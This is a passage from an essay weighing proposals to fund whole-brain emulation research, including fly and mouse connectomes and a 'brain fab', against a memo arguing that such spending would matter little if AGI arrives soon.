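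Schons also wants $5 million to $50 million to automate proofreading, $50 million to $100 million to test whether scans of dead tissue can predict how living neurons behave, and up to $5 million to attract people to the field. Altogether, these projects and the insect emulation would cost at most about $255 million. The four largest AI spenders together planned to spend that much on buildings and equipment every three and a half hours in 2026.

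Schons believes poor organisation is also slowing the field. The scientists who record living brains, map dead ones and build models mostly work in separate laboratories. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the roundworm, had to rely on other people's data and couldn't decide which experiments to run next. About 300 people worked on the fruit fly map, compared with thousands on the Human Genome Project. Schons proposes a "brain fab", a single facility that would do everything from recording to modelling.

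The memo objects that such a small field could not spend $1 billion well in a short time. New laboratories take years to hire and train people, so the memo predicts that the money would have essentially no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. A mouse connectome finished before AGI might also turn out to lack the molecules that mattered. The most valuable early project would be to work out the update rules, but hardly anyone is doing this, and it may need AI that is close to AGI.

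These positions are closer than they seem. Schons wants to spend about $100 million over several years on small animals, which a small field could absorb much more easily than $1 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that human emulation depends on technological breakthroughs as well as a concerted effort to industrialise the work. The main disagreement is whether the results would still be useful once AI could do the research itself. If AGI is two years away, the memo is probably right that the results would save very little time. If AGI is twenty years away, or governments stop AI soon, a working fly emulation in the early 2030s could matter a great deal, because researchers would know which data to collect from larger brains.

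Schons's date for human emulation also assumes generous funding. A large programme might therefore be needed to achieve emulation by the late 2040s, and with less money it might come in the late 2050s. In that case, funding would cut the wait in the pause model from about 30 years to 20. The greatest possible benefit of funding would fall from 25% to 15%, and the pause would have to last about 25 years on average for funding to help that much.

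According to the memo, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the amount now going into AI, would bring emulation forward, but spending on that scale is unlikely before AGI. A long pause in AI development could free some engineers and computers for brain research. It would probably not free as much money, because investors fund AI companies in the hope of profits that a pause would delay or prevent.
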